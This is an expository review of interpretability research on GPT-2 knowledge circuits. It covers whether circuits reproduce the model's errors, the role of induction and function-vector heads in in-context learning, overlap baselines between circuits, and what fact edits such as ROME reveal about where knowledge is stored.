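The extension also helped when replacement values came from other prompts, raising error agreement from 40.9 to 60.9 percent and correct agreement from 91.4 to 97.7 percent. But on a fresh set of 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 points the search was meant to allow. The random extensions typically doubled error agreement too, so some of the gain probably comes from including more of the model. A quarter of the errors on the main test remained unexplained.

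### How an object word can change the name

One of the recovered errors comes from the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", but GPT-2 small prefers "Courtney". The manual circuit includes name movers, which copy a name to the output, and inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. It leaves out heads that carry information from the object, "bone". With those heads restored, the mistake develops as follows:

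1. The added heads pass on information from the word "bone".
2. This changes how the inhibition heads read the information about "Courtney" at its second mention.
3. The altered inhibition signal changes the name movers' queries (the vectors that help determine where a head attends), so they attend more to "Courtney".
4. The name movers copy "Courtney" to the output.

Zhang and colleagues tested this account on all 137 newly recovered errors. When they copied the altered inhibition signal into the original circuit's name movers, the circuit chose the model's wrong name on 120 of the prompts. They also replaced what the added heads read from the object with what those heads would have read from "snack". This restored the right name on 107 prompts, but 68 of those corrections disappeared when the researchers held the inhibition heads' outputs fixed.

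This is strong evidence that the object affects the answer partly through the inhibition heads. The 39 corrections that survived must have happened another way, and Zhang and colleagues don't know which feature of the object matters. They also traced a second computation that the circuit omits, in which heads in the first layer change how the model represents the right name before the name movers attend to it. In one prompt, this favored "Vanessa" over the right answer, "Katie". Copying the name movers' altered keys (the vectors their queries are matched against) into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the same 137 errors, so for at least 18 of them, either change alone was enough to produce the error.

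An earlier study found signs that the circuit was missing something about objects. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for prompts on which the manual circuit's output differed most from the model's. They found that the worst cases often involved a "kiss" or a "necklace", and suggested that components outside the circuit might become active when an object is romantic. "Bone" is not romantic, so objects may have a more general influence. The replacement values in their tests could also come from prompts with a different object, which might explain some of the differences.

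### The same test for factual recall

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether knowledge circuits reproduce the model's wrong answers. Yao and colleagues scored their circuits only against the correct answer. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) scores its knowledge circuits by the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one, but that wrong answer comes from an altered prompt and may not be the mistake the model would make.

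The closest existing result comes from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small using 9,543 factual prompts about 12 relations and trained each circuit to reproduce the model's top answer, whether right or wrong. The circuits scored 96.6 percent when the method removed only edges and 98.5 percent when it also removed individual weights.

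The paper calls this score accuracy, but doesn't make clear whether it measures how often the circuit's answers are correct or how often they match the model's. A match with the model seems more likely, because GPT-2 small could hardly answer 97 percent of such prompts correctly. They ask for facts such as the headquarters of a shipping company and the record label of a little-known singer. If the score does measure agreement with the model, and the model was wrong on at least half of the prompts, then error agreement must have been at least 93 percent. If it measures correctness, the circuits probably did far better than the model and failed to reproduce most of its errors. Reporting the two kinds of agreement separately would settle this.

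A circuit that scores higher than its model can't reproduce all of the model's errors, because it must get right some prompts that the model gets wrong. The held-out scores for countries' languages imply that Yao and colleagues' circuit shared at most 30 percent of the model's misses. A miss here means that the right answer was outside the top ten, whereas error agreement compares top answers. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found two circuits in GPT-2 that gave the right name on every prompt in its test, so neither reproduced any mistakes the model may have made on those prompts.

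A proper test on factual recall could go as follows:

1. Choose a relation on which the model makes plenty of mistakes, and record its top answer to every question. Zhang and colleagues left out two tasks with only five and seven errors because the estimates would have been too imprecise, and a relation with two dozen countries may have the same problem.
2. Build the circuit from one set of facts and freeze it.
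3. Run it on different facts, and report agreement separately for those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, with and without matched margins.
4. When the circuit fails to reproduce an error, record whether it gives the right answer or another wrong one. The right answer suggests that something outside the circuit caused the mistake. A different wrong answer suggests that the circuit has lost information the model uses.
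5. Compare the circuit with simple alternatives, such as always giving the model's most common wrong answer, or using the circuit for another relation with the same kinds of answers.

The last step matters because a model may give the same wrong answer repeatedly. If it answers "English" for half of the countries it gets wrong, a circuit that always outputs "English" will have an error agreement of 50 percent.

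The choice of candidate answers also affects this test. If we allow only the names of currencies, we can't count "Malaysian" as an answer to the question about Malaysia's currency, so the test misses this mistake. Allowing the whole vocabulary avoids this, but then the circuit may fail for trivial reasons, such as choosing "the" before the name of a currency. A reasonable compromise is to include every plausible answer and every answer the full model gives.

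Yao and colleagues use their knowledge circuits to explain hallucination, so the circuits need to account for the model's wrong answers. A circuit meant to explain only successful recall would not have to. This applies whether or not the model ever learned the fact, because if the model is guessing and the circuit is responsible for its answers, the circuit should make the same guess.

Yu, Niu and colleagues argue that KL divergence over the whole vocabulary penalizes a circuit for losing behaviour unrelated to its task, and they prefer accuracy. Error agreement is a good compromise because it ignores most of the vocabulary but still compares the circuit with the model rather than with the correct answers.

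Zhang and colleagues describe error reproduction as necessary but not sufficient for a circuit to explain a model's behaviour. One of their experiments shows why it isn't sufficient. They added a fitted constant to each answer letter's score in a circuit for science questions from the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Without any change to the circuit itself, error agreement on 169 reserved questions rose from 38.5 to 62.8 percent and correct agreement from 59.3 to 70.3 percent. A knowledge circuit with high error agreement would still need causal tests like the ones on the word "bone" to show that it makes the model's mistakes for the same reasons.

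## In-context learning as a test of the circuit

A model that answers a question wrongly will often answer it correctly if its prompt begins with a solved example. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model's behaviour changes while its weights stay the same. In their second behavioural test, Yao and colleagues found that a solved example adds new attention heads to the knowledge circuit, and that the model does much worse without those heads. But the new heads could matter whether or not the original circuit still supplies the fact.

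### Circuits with and without a demonstration

The experiment has four steps:

1. Find questions that the model gets wrong by itself (zero-shot) but right after a demonstration, or solved example.
2. Extract one circuit for the bare question and another for the question with its demonstration.
3. List the attention heads that appear only in the second circuit.
4. Ablate those heads, and compare the damage with that from ablating random heads.

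Yao and colleagues illustrate a case in which the demonstration is "The comparative form of small is smaller". The question after it could be "The comparative form of big is". The new heads attended mainly to the demonstration, and the researchers identified them as induction heads.

Some new heads were bound to appear because the longer prompt contains words that the bare question lacks. The zero-shot circuit may also be a poor baseline. If ACDC extracts it from a question the model gets wrong, it may find only fragments of the mechanism the model uses when it answers correctly. A head could then look new only because the first search missed it. Extracting the zero-shot circuit from questions the model answers correctly would reduce this risk.

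### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a passage mentions "Marie Curie" and later reaches "Marie" again:

1. At the first mention, a head in an earlier layer copies information about "Marie" into the vector at the next position, "Curie". That vector now records which token came before it.
2. At the second "Marie", the induction head's query matches positions whose preceding token was "Marie".
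3. The head therefore attends to "Curie".
4. It copies "Curie" to the output, which makes "Curie" more likely as the next token.

An induction head therefore depends on an earlier head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls this dependence composition. It also notes that the effects of ablating several heads don't simply add up. For example, an MLP that normally uses two heads may work reasonably well with only one.

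Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured induction by giving a model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. They scored each head by the share of its attention that fits the induction pattern:

$$S_I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{50} \alpha_{50+k,\;k+1}.$$

Here $\alpha_{p,q}$ is the head's attention from position $p$ to position $q$, and $T$ is its total attention, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Position $50+k$ holds the second occurrence of token $k$, and position $k+1$ holds the token after its first occurrence. Because the tokens are random, neither grammar nor stored facts can explain a high score.

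Yao and colleagues report where the new heads attend, but they don't report a score of this kind. Simple induction would also give the wrong answer in their example. At the final "is", the head would attend to the word after the earlier "is" and copy "smaller", but the right answer is "bigger". If the new heads help, they must do something other than copy the demonstration's answer, such as indicate that the answer should be a comparative.

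### Ablating the new heads

Yao and colleagues report the ablation for five relations. The last two columns, calculated from their scores, show how many points each ablation removes.

| Relation | Intact model | New heads ablated | Random heads ablated | Loss, new heads | Loss, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective comparative | 62.24 | 32.55 | 58.18 | 29.69 | 4.06 |
| Word sentiment | 89.02 | 55.50 | 88.61 | 33.52 | 0.41 |
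| Substance's phase of matter | 78.74 | 52.85 | 71.24 | 25.89 | 7.50 |
| Occupation and gender | 86.97 | 59.54 | 86.54 | 27.43 | 0.43 |
| Person's occupation | 35.17 | 23.27 | 31.60 | 11.90 | 3.57 |

The new heads matter more than the random ones for every relation, usually by a wide margin. But the paper leaves out details needed to judge how strong this result is. It doesn't name the model or give the unit of the scores, though the text refers to a drop in probability. It also doesn't give the number of random heads, whether they came from the same layers as the new ones, how many random sets the researchers tried, or how much the results varied. The comparison would be unfair if, for example, they ablated ten new heads but only one random head.

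*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a better control. It zeroes the outputs of the 2 percent of heads in each layer that behave most like induction heads, then does the same to an equal number of random heads in each layer. This rules out that the chosen heads matter only because of how many there are or which layers they are in.

But even a matched control wouldn't remove the effect of selection. ACDC keeps an edge because deleting it lowers the probability of the right answer. If Yao and colleagues ablated the new heads on the same prompts they used to find them, that probability was almost certain to fall. A fair test would ablate the heads on new questions, and the paper doesn't make clear whether any of the scores come from such a test.

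The choice of relations is also a problem for an argument about recall. Yao and colleagues class only one of them, people's occupations, as factual. Zero-shot, GPT-2 medium had the right sentiment in its top ten for only 14 of 60 words. There are presumably very few sentiment labels, so a model that leaves the right one out of its top ten has probably failed to recognize what kind of answer the prompt calls for. A demonstration can fix that without helping the model recall anything about the word. For the relation between occupation and gender, GPT-2 medium already had the right answer in its top ten for all 19 occupations. When its initial answer was "wrong", the right one must therefore have been in the top ten but not first, unless the experiment used a different model.

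A person's occupation is harder to guess from a format. GPT-2 medium had the right occupation in its top ten for 57 of 821 people, and after a demonstration the score was still only 35.17. Ablating the new heads reduced that score by about a third. Across all five relations, between 52 and 68 percent of the score remained after ablation. The original circuit might account for the remainder, but other heads that read the demonstration might also contribute, or later components might have compensated for the ablation.

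### Demonstrations as instructions to recall

Yao and colleagues connect their new heads to function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. A function vector represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. To construct one, Todd and colleagues did the following:

1. They ran the model on prompts with several demonstrations of a task and averaged each head's output at the last token.
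2. They shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that the examples no longer illustrated the task. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the first step, and recorded how much the right answer's probability rose.
3. They selected the heads with the largest average effect across many tasks (ten heads in GPT-J) and added up their average outputs for the task in question:

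$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is a head's average output on task $t$.

They then added $v_t$ to the residual stream while the model processed a question with no demonstrations. This raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent for GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Each model's figures cover only questions it could answer after ten demonstrations.

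The result for capital cities is the most relevant to knowledge circuits. With the function vector, GPT-J gave the right capital 83.2 percent of the time. The vector was the same for every country, so the rest of the model must have supplied the particular capital. Todd and colleagues also found that the vectors had much less effect in late layers, which suggests that they trigger computation in the layers that follow. These results are strong evidence that a demonstration can prompt a model to recall a fact it already stores, but they don't identify which components recall it.

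The vector may work partly by indicating what kind of answer is needed. When decoded through the output matrix, the capital-city vector gave high scores to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". Todd and colleagues built a substitute vector that matched the original only on its 100 highest-scoring tokens, and it reached 58 percent on capitals, though this varied considerably between runs. The same kind of substitute reached only 5 percent on antonyms, so some tasks need more than a list of likely answers.

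Yao and colleagues' new heads could be induction heads or function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds in 12 models, including GPT-2 medium. The top 2 percent of heads on each measure did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the others. However, function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, so researchers could easily attribute an effect to induction when it comes from the function-vector mechanism.

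Yin and Steinhardt separated the two kinds of head by ablating induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads alone, and vice versa. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten demonstrations in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads lowered it much more. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds had similar effects. GPT-2 medium has 345 million parameters, so copying might still contribute to its in-context learning. Calculating both scores for each of the new heads would be a simple way to find out.

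*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors were effective mainly when extracted at the colon just before the answer, and could not get them to work without demonstrations on Gemma 3 models. Other researchers extract "task vectors" from the whole residual stream, without first choosing a set of heads. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), task vectors can partially recover the effect of demonstrations. Both kinds of vector represent what the model should do with the question, but they don't show which circuit then supplies the answer.

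### When the prompt contains the answer

A demonstration about another country can only help the model recall France's language, but the model can copy the answer from a prompt that states it. Yao and colleagues mention that demonstrations can come from retrieval-augmented generation, which adds relevant documents to the prompt. Those documents will often contain the answer, unlike the demonstration about "small" and "smaller".

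Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found that putting the answer in the prompt can change how a model produces it. They chose capitals that GPT-2 XL could recall without help, then gave it one true and one false statement about the capital before asking the question. The model chose the true answer 97.6 percent of the time. But blocking attention from the last position to different parts of the prompt showed that the model was copying the capital from the true statement and no longer extracting it from the country's name.

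So a model can store a fact and give the right answer without getting that answer from its recall mechanism. Stored knowledge may have helped it choose between the statements, but the paper's template puts the true one first, so their order might also explain the choice.

A model can copy a false answer from the prompt while the stored fact is still available. With only a false statement in the prompt, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 59.2 percent of the time. This rate rose to 97.9 percent after Jin and colleagues zeroed heads that favored the answer in the prompt. Zeroing heads selected using questions about capitals also raised the rate of true answers about official languages, from 42.2 to 74.4 percent. The zeroed heads therefore seem to handle information from the prompt in general, not just information about capitals.

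*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar conflict by giving GPT-2 short prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model preferred the false answer in 96 percent of cases. Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, did the most to favor "Apple" over "Google", by attending to "Google" and lowering its score. Multiplying that attention by five made the model prefer the true answer in half of cases.

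This suggests another explanation for the heads in Yao and colleagues' experiment. A head that attends to "smaller" in the demonstration and suppresses it would make "bigger" more likely. Ablating that head would make the right answer less likely, even though the head carries no information about the comparative of "big". Checking which tokens each new head promotes and suppresses would test this.

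Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings of Ortu and colleagues in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, but found problems with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model could recall without the false statement, but the true answer was GPT-2 small's top prediction for just 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. Many prompts also contained the answer in the subject, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", so the model didn't need to recall the company.

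Changing the wording of the prompt mattered about as much as intervening on the two heads. In a corrected dataset, GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 5 percent of the original prompts and to 49.8 percent of a somewhat different set whose second sentence was a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" A question breaks up the repetition that encourages copying. Comparisons between kinds of demonstration should therefore keep the wording of the final question the same.

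The heads may also be harder to find in newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found that the heads were less specialized. Intervening on the most influential ones raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 percent.

### Does the original circuit still supply the fact?

To find out, researchers could ablate the zero-shot circuit while leaving the demonstration in the prompt. They should build the circuit beforehand, from other facts of the same relation that the model recalls unaided. They should also ablate it only at the positions of the question. Otherwise the answer might disappear just because the ablation stopped the model from processing the demonstration.

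Comparing different demonstrations would show whether the circuit's role depends on what the prompt provides. The table uses the question about France for simplicity, but a real experiment would need facts that the model gets wrong without a demonstration.

| Demonstration | What it provides | Expected result of removing the circuit, if the circuit supplies the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The official language of Japan is Japanese. | The format and a correct example | The model loses "French" |
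| The official language of Japan is Portuguese. | The format and an incorrect example | The model loses "French" |
| The official language of France is French. | The answer | The model can still copy "French" |

If the model still answers "French" in the first two cases, it probably has another route to the fact. If it stops answering "French" in all three, the circuit may include components that the model needs for almost any answer, even one it copies. Removing a different relation's circuit would help distinguish that broader damage from damage to recall. If the new heads do the copying, removing them as well should make the model stop answering "French" in the third case.

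When a relation has few possible answers, the researchers would also have to check that the example and the question don't have the same answer. If the example is that water is a liquid, the model could answer correctly about any other liquid by copying the answer from the example.

An interchange test would disrupt the model less than ablation. Researchers could put the same demonstration about Brazil before the questions about France and Japan, then replace the circuit's values for France with its values for Japan. If the answer for France changes to "Japanese", the circuit carries the fact that determines the answer even when a demonstration is present. If the answer stays "French", the information about France must be reaching the output some other way.

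Researchers could also replace the demonstration with a function vector. The prompt would then contain nothing to copy, and the vector would be the same for every country, so a high rate of correct answers would have to come from stored knowledge. If removing the knowledge circuit made the model get those answers wrong, and removing another relation's circuit did not, this would be much better evidence that the model uses the circuit than the appearance of new heads is.

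## Reversed, two-step and edited facts as tests of reuse

A model that has stored a fact should be able to use it for more than completing one prompt. If GPT-2 recalls France's official language through a particular circuit, it should also use that circuit when a question reverses the fact or needs it as one step in a longer question. Editing the fact should also change the model's answers to those related questions. Yao and colleagues looked at all three cases. For reversed and two-step facts, they mostly counted the components that two circuits share, which means little until we know how many components unrelated circuits share.

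### Facts in reverse

Language models can often recall a fact in only one direction, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. A model might name Bruce Wayne when asked who Batman really is, but fail to name Batman when asked about Bruce Wayne. The three-step account of recall suggests how this could arise. The first question needs the early MLPs to retrieve "Bruce Wayne" at the word "Batman", and the second needs them to retrieve "Batman" at "Bruce Wayne". The model could learn either association without the other, even if the same attention heads carried both answers to the end of the prompt.

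Yao and colleagues did not test such failures. They took facts that link superheroes to the people behind them and kept only those that the model got right in both directions. They then extracted a circuit for each direction and measured how many nodes the two had in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|N_A \cap N_B|}{|N_A|},$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the sets of nodes in the two circuits. The overlap was about 70 percent, and the mover heads were identical. They suggest that the model may store the related information in the same place.

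The identical mover heads don't show this. A mover head carries whatever information it finds at the subject's position, so one head could serve two associations that the MLPs store separately. We also can't tell whether the overlap is related to the model's success in both directions, because there is no comparison with facts that the model knows in only one direction. The sample was probably small too. GPT-2 medium had the right person in its top ten for only 28 of the dataset's 100 superheroes, even before excluding the facts it failed in reverse.

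Ablation would be more informative than counting nodes. Researchers could freeze the circuit for one direction, remove it, and check whether the model also loses the reversed facts it used to get right.

### Two-step questions

To complete "The official currency of the home country of Thierry Mugler is", a model could first recall that Mugler comes from France, and then recall France's currency. Yao and colleagues took questions like this that the model answered correctly, both as a whole and one step at a time. They compared the circuit for the two-step question with the circuit for each step, and with the circuit for an "integrated" relation, a single relation that replaces two. For example, "mother tongue" can stand in for the language of someone's hometown.

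| Single-step circuit | Nodes also in the two-step circuit | Edges also in the two-step circuit |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 83.33% | 63.20% |
| Second step | 70.27% | 45.27% |
| Integrated relation | 71.42% | 49.42% |

They concluded that the model uses a large part of the single-step circuits, especially the mover heads, to answer the longer question. But this measure divides the overlap by the size of the single-step circuit and doesn't account for the size of the two-step one. A larger two-step circuit will contain more of any other circuit, and the complete model would score 100 percent. The two-step prompt also shares the subject and the words for the first relation with a single-step prompt, so heads that attend to those words may appear in both circuits even if the model doesn't work in two steps.

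There is some reason to think it doesn't. When Yao and colleagues deleted the text of the first step, leaving only the subject and the second relation, GPT-2 and TinyLlama could still give the right answer. In the Mugler example, the shortened prompt would be something like "The official currency of Thierry Mugler is". Yao and colleagues took this as further evidence that recall combines relation heads with information gathered about the subject.

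That may be right, but it undermines the idea that the model reuses a circuit for recalling home countries. The name "Thierry Mugler" might activate many associations with France, including its currency, and the relation heads could then pick out the currency without any intermediate step. Or the model might be filling in the missing words sensibly, since people don't have official currencies. The overlap figures don't show which explanation is right. Yao and colleagues report that the effect was much weaker in an aligned model (one trained further to behave as people want), and say this needs more investigation.

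### How much overlap to expect anyway

Any two circuits in GPT-2 medium will share some nodes by chance. The model has 410 nodes: 384 attention heads, 24 MLPs, the input and the output. Suppose two circuits of 100 nodes each both include the input, the output and every MLP. If their other 74 nodes were heads chosen at random, they would share about 14 heads, for a total overlap of about 40 percent. Circuits are much less likely to share edges by chance. Two random sets of 329 edges, the size of the circuit for countries' languages, would share only one or two of the model's 81,000 edges. The edge overlaps of 45 to 63 percent for two-step questions are therefore better evidence of reuse than the node overlaps.

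Chance is still too low a baseline, because a discovery method doesn't choose components at random. It may pick the same ones for almost any prompt, either because the model always needs them or because the method favors them. A fairer baseline is the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this in five models with between two and four billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, name completion, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10 percent of components with the highest attribution scores, which estimate how much each component affects the answer. They then defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these single-prompt circuits. They measured overlap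 with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|N_A \cap N_B|}{|N_A \cup N_B|}.$$

Circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 when Li and Subramani scored components with EAP-IG. To compare this with Yao and colleagues' figures, suppose that two circuits are the same size and share a proportion $x$ of their nodes. Then $J = x/(2-x)$, so

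$$x = \frac{2J}{1+J} = \frac{2(0.56)}{1.56} \approx 0.72.$$

Unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions therefore shared about as many nodes as a superhero fact and its reverse. The node overlaps for the second step and the integrated relation are also about the same, and only the first step's 83 percent is clearly higher. This comparison is only suggestive, because Li and Subramani used different models, a different discovery method and circuits of a different size. Still, it means that a 70 percent overlap doesn't clearly show that a model uses the same fact to answer two questions.

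Li and Subramani note that Jack Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium reuses 78 percent of the attention heads in its name-completion circuit for a task about coloured objects. Merullo and colleagues took this as evidence that the tasks share an algorithm, but Li and Subramani object that a shared component might be one that every task needs.

A circuit's contents can depend more on the discovery method than on the task. When Li and Subramani repeated their EAP-IG analysis with a second attribution method, RelP, the two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, which made them less alike than the circuits EAP-IG found for different tasks. Yao and colleagues used ACDC, so some of the overlap between their circuits could reflect what ACDC tends to select.

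Overlap also depends on the units that make up the circuit. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, built circuits from GPT-2's individual parameters. Circuits with 5 percent of the parameters shared 13 to 18 percent of them across tasks, while random circuits shared 5 percent. Circuits with half of the parameters shared 58 to 61 percent, but chance alone would give 50. Even closely related tasks could have quite different circuits. The circuits for two tests of whether a noun agrees with the word before it, such as "this" or "these", sometimes overlapped no more than those for less similar tasks.

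### Removing the wrong circuit

Two circuits can share most of their nodes and still differ in the ones that matter. To check, Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and measured the damage to every task. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. With $n$ tasks, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

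A large gap means that task $A$ depends on its own circuit more than on the others. If the gap is near zero, removing another task's circuit harms task $A$ about as much as removing its own.

They also measured consistency, the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the circuit for the whole task. They did all this once with circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLPs) and once with circuits made of individual MLP neurons.

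| Measure | Whole components, EAP-IG | Whole components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of whole components were consistent across prompts but barely specific to their tasks. Ablating them generally did more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type, but the damage extended to most tasks. Ablating a task's neuron circuit hurt that task far more than the others, except in name completion, where accuracy didn't change. However, few of the same neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. In one of the models, circuits of learned features behaved much like circuits of neurons.

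A circuit could be partly specific to its task even when the gap is small. If ablating either of two circuits reduces accuracy to zero, the gap is zero, even if one circuit contains parts that only its own task needs. Li and Subramani addressed this by splitting each pair of circuits into the shared part and the parts unique to each task. For this test, they limited the circuits to components that appeared for every prompt. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components unique to a task usually hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was again the exception, since removing its unique components reduced accuracy on addition by 95 percent and on the other tasks by 25 percent.

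Many of the components that the circuits share are MLPs. In one Llama 3.2 model, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. One of the other three was a head that mostly attends to the start of the text. Li and Subramani suggest, as one explanation for the overlap, that two tasks may use different computations inside the same MLP, since each MLP contains thousands of neurons.

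The same problem probably affects knowledge circuits, because Yao and colleagues also treated each MLP as a single node. If the circuits for official languages and currencies share an MLP, that MLP could hold separate information for each. Li and Subramani also raise the possibility that reuse is a strength. A model with one general recall mechanism might apply it to new facts more easily than a model with a separate mechanism for each relation. But if a model has a general mechanism, finding its components in the circuit for a reversed fact would show that the model is recalling something, not that it is using the same stored fact.

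These results may not carry over to knowledge circuits, because only the science questions clearly require stored knowledge and Li and Subramani did not test multi-step tasks. But their conclusions held when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. A necessity test for knowledge circuits could use the same design, with relations such as capitals and currencies in place of tasks.

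### What happens inside an edited model

An edit changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. This is a more active test of reuse than an overlap figure, because if the model recalls the fact through a circuit, that circuit should carry the new answer after the edit.

Yao and colleagues compared two ways of editing GPT-2. ROME treats an MLP as a store that takes a key representing a subject and returns a value representing information about that subject. It makes a small change to one MLP's weights so that the subject's key returns a new value. The other method, FT-M, uses ordinary fine-tuning to train one MLP layer on the new answer.

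They used both ROME and fine-tuning to teach the model that Intel created the Platform Controller Hub, a type of computer chip. Before the edit, the probability of "Intel" was almost zero, and the mover head L15H3 attended to "controller" and output it. After the ROME edit, the head output "Intel" instead, and "Intel" rose gradually through the layers, reaching the top of the ranking by layer 15. Fine-tuning layer 0 made that layer's MLP give "Intel" a logit of more than 10, which put it at the top of the ranking immediately. Similarly, when layers 6, 12 and 18 were edited, the new answer jumped up the ranking at the edited layer with fine-tuning but peaked a few layers later with ROME.

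The ROME result illustrates well what a mover head does. The edit changed an upstream MLP and left the head's weights alone, yet the head carried different information to the end of the prompt. But this evidence comes from reading the head's output, and Yao and colleagues don't report removing the head from the edited model to see whether "Intel" disappears. The example is also poorly suited to showing that a recall circuit is in use, because the original model didn't know the answer, so the edit couldn't have redirected an existing recall of this fact.

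With both methods, the edited models also tended to answer "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server, a Microsoft product unrelated to the edit. Either the edits changed something that many facts about computing share, or they made "Intel" more likely in general. Asking about subjects increasingly unlike the Platform Controller Hub would help distinguish these explanations. For example, if the edited models also answered "Intel" when asked who wrote *Hamlet*, that would support the second explanation.

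Two-step questions exposed another failure. Yao and colleagues edited a model to change Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, then asked it for the currency and capital of his home country. The unedited model had answered both questions correctly. The edited model answered "China" to both instead of naming China's currency and capital. A mover head that extracted the final answer in the original two-step circuit extracted "China" after the edit.

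The new fact therefore reached part of the two-step circuit, but the model didn't use it as the first step towards an answer. Yao and colleagues say that the edited information "saturates" the circuit. We could test this by asking the edited model about Mugler's profession. If the answer is still "China", the edit has attached the word to Mugler so strongly that the relation in the question no longer affects the answer. The failure would then reflect a crude edit, and we could learn very little from it about how the unedited model answers two-step questions.

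### A successful edit doesn't locate the fact

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores something by showing that changing that place changes the model's behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the places that seem to hold a fact are also the best places to edit it. The study located 652 facts in GPT-J using causal tracing, the form of activation patching that had guided ROME's choice of layer. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

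They then edited each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}.$$

If edits work by overwriting a stored fact, they should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (-0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

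The figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But they found the same mismatch with other editing methods, with another model, and with other measures of success, including whether the edit carried over to paraphrases and left facts about similar subjects unchanged.

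They then tried tasks closer to what tracing measures, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the tasks and methods, tracing never explained more than about 3 percent of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained. This was true even for erasure, which we might expect to depend on finding where the fact is. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that closely imitates the tracing procedure.

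Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. An edit at one layer may override what the model has built up at others. In their view, tracing still shows where the model carries information, but that is a different question from where to intervene to change the answer. Yao and colleagues cite this work and take a similar view of their own edits, which they think may add signals to the circuit without changing what the model has stored.

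In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) adapted methods for aligning whole models to find the best possible edit at a chosen location. In their example, the best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model, even though the evidence from editing had seemed strong. They conclude that a successful local edit gives little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. The "Intel" edits are a smaller example of this problem, since changes at several layers all produced the desired answer. An edit inside a knowledge circuit would therefore tell us much about the circuit only if it worked better than equally well-chosen edits outside it.

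Ge and colleagues made a similar comparison and found the reverse. They took a circuit with half of GPT-2's parameters and fine-tuned it on false facts, such as that a British Shorthair is a kind of dog, while holding the other half of the parameters at zero. They also fine-tuned the other half while holding the circuit at zero. After fine-tuning, the median probability of the new answer was about 0.04 percent in the circuit and 99 percent in the rest of the model. Random halves of the model showed no such difference.

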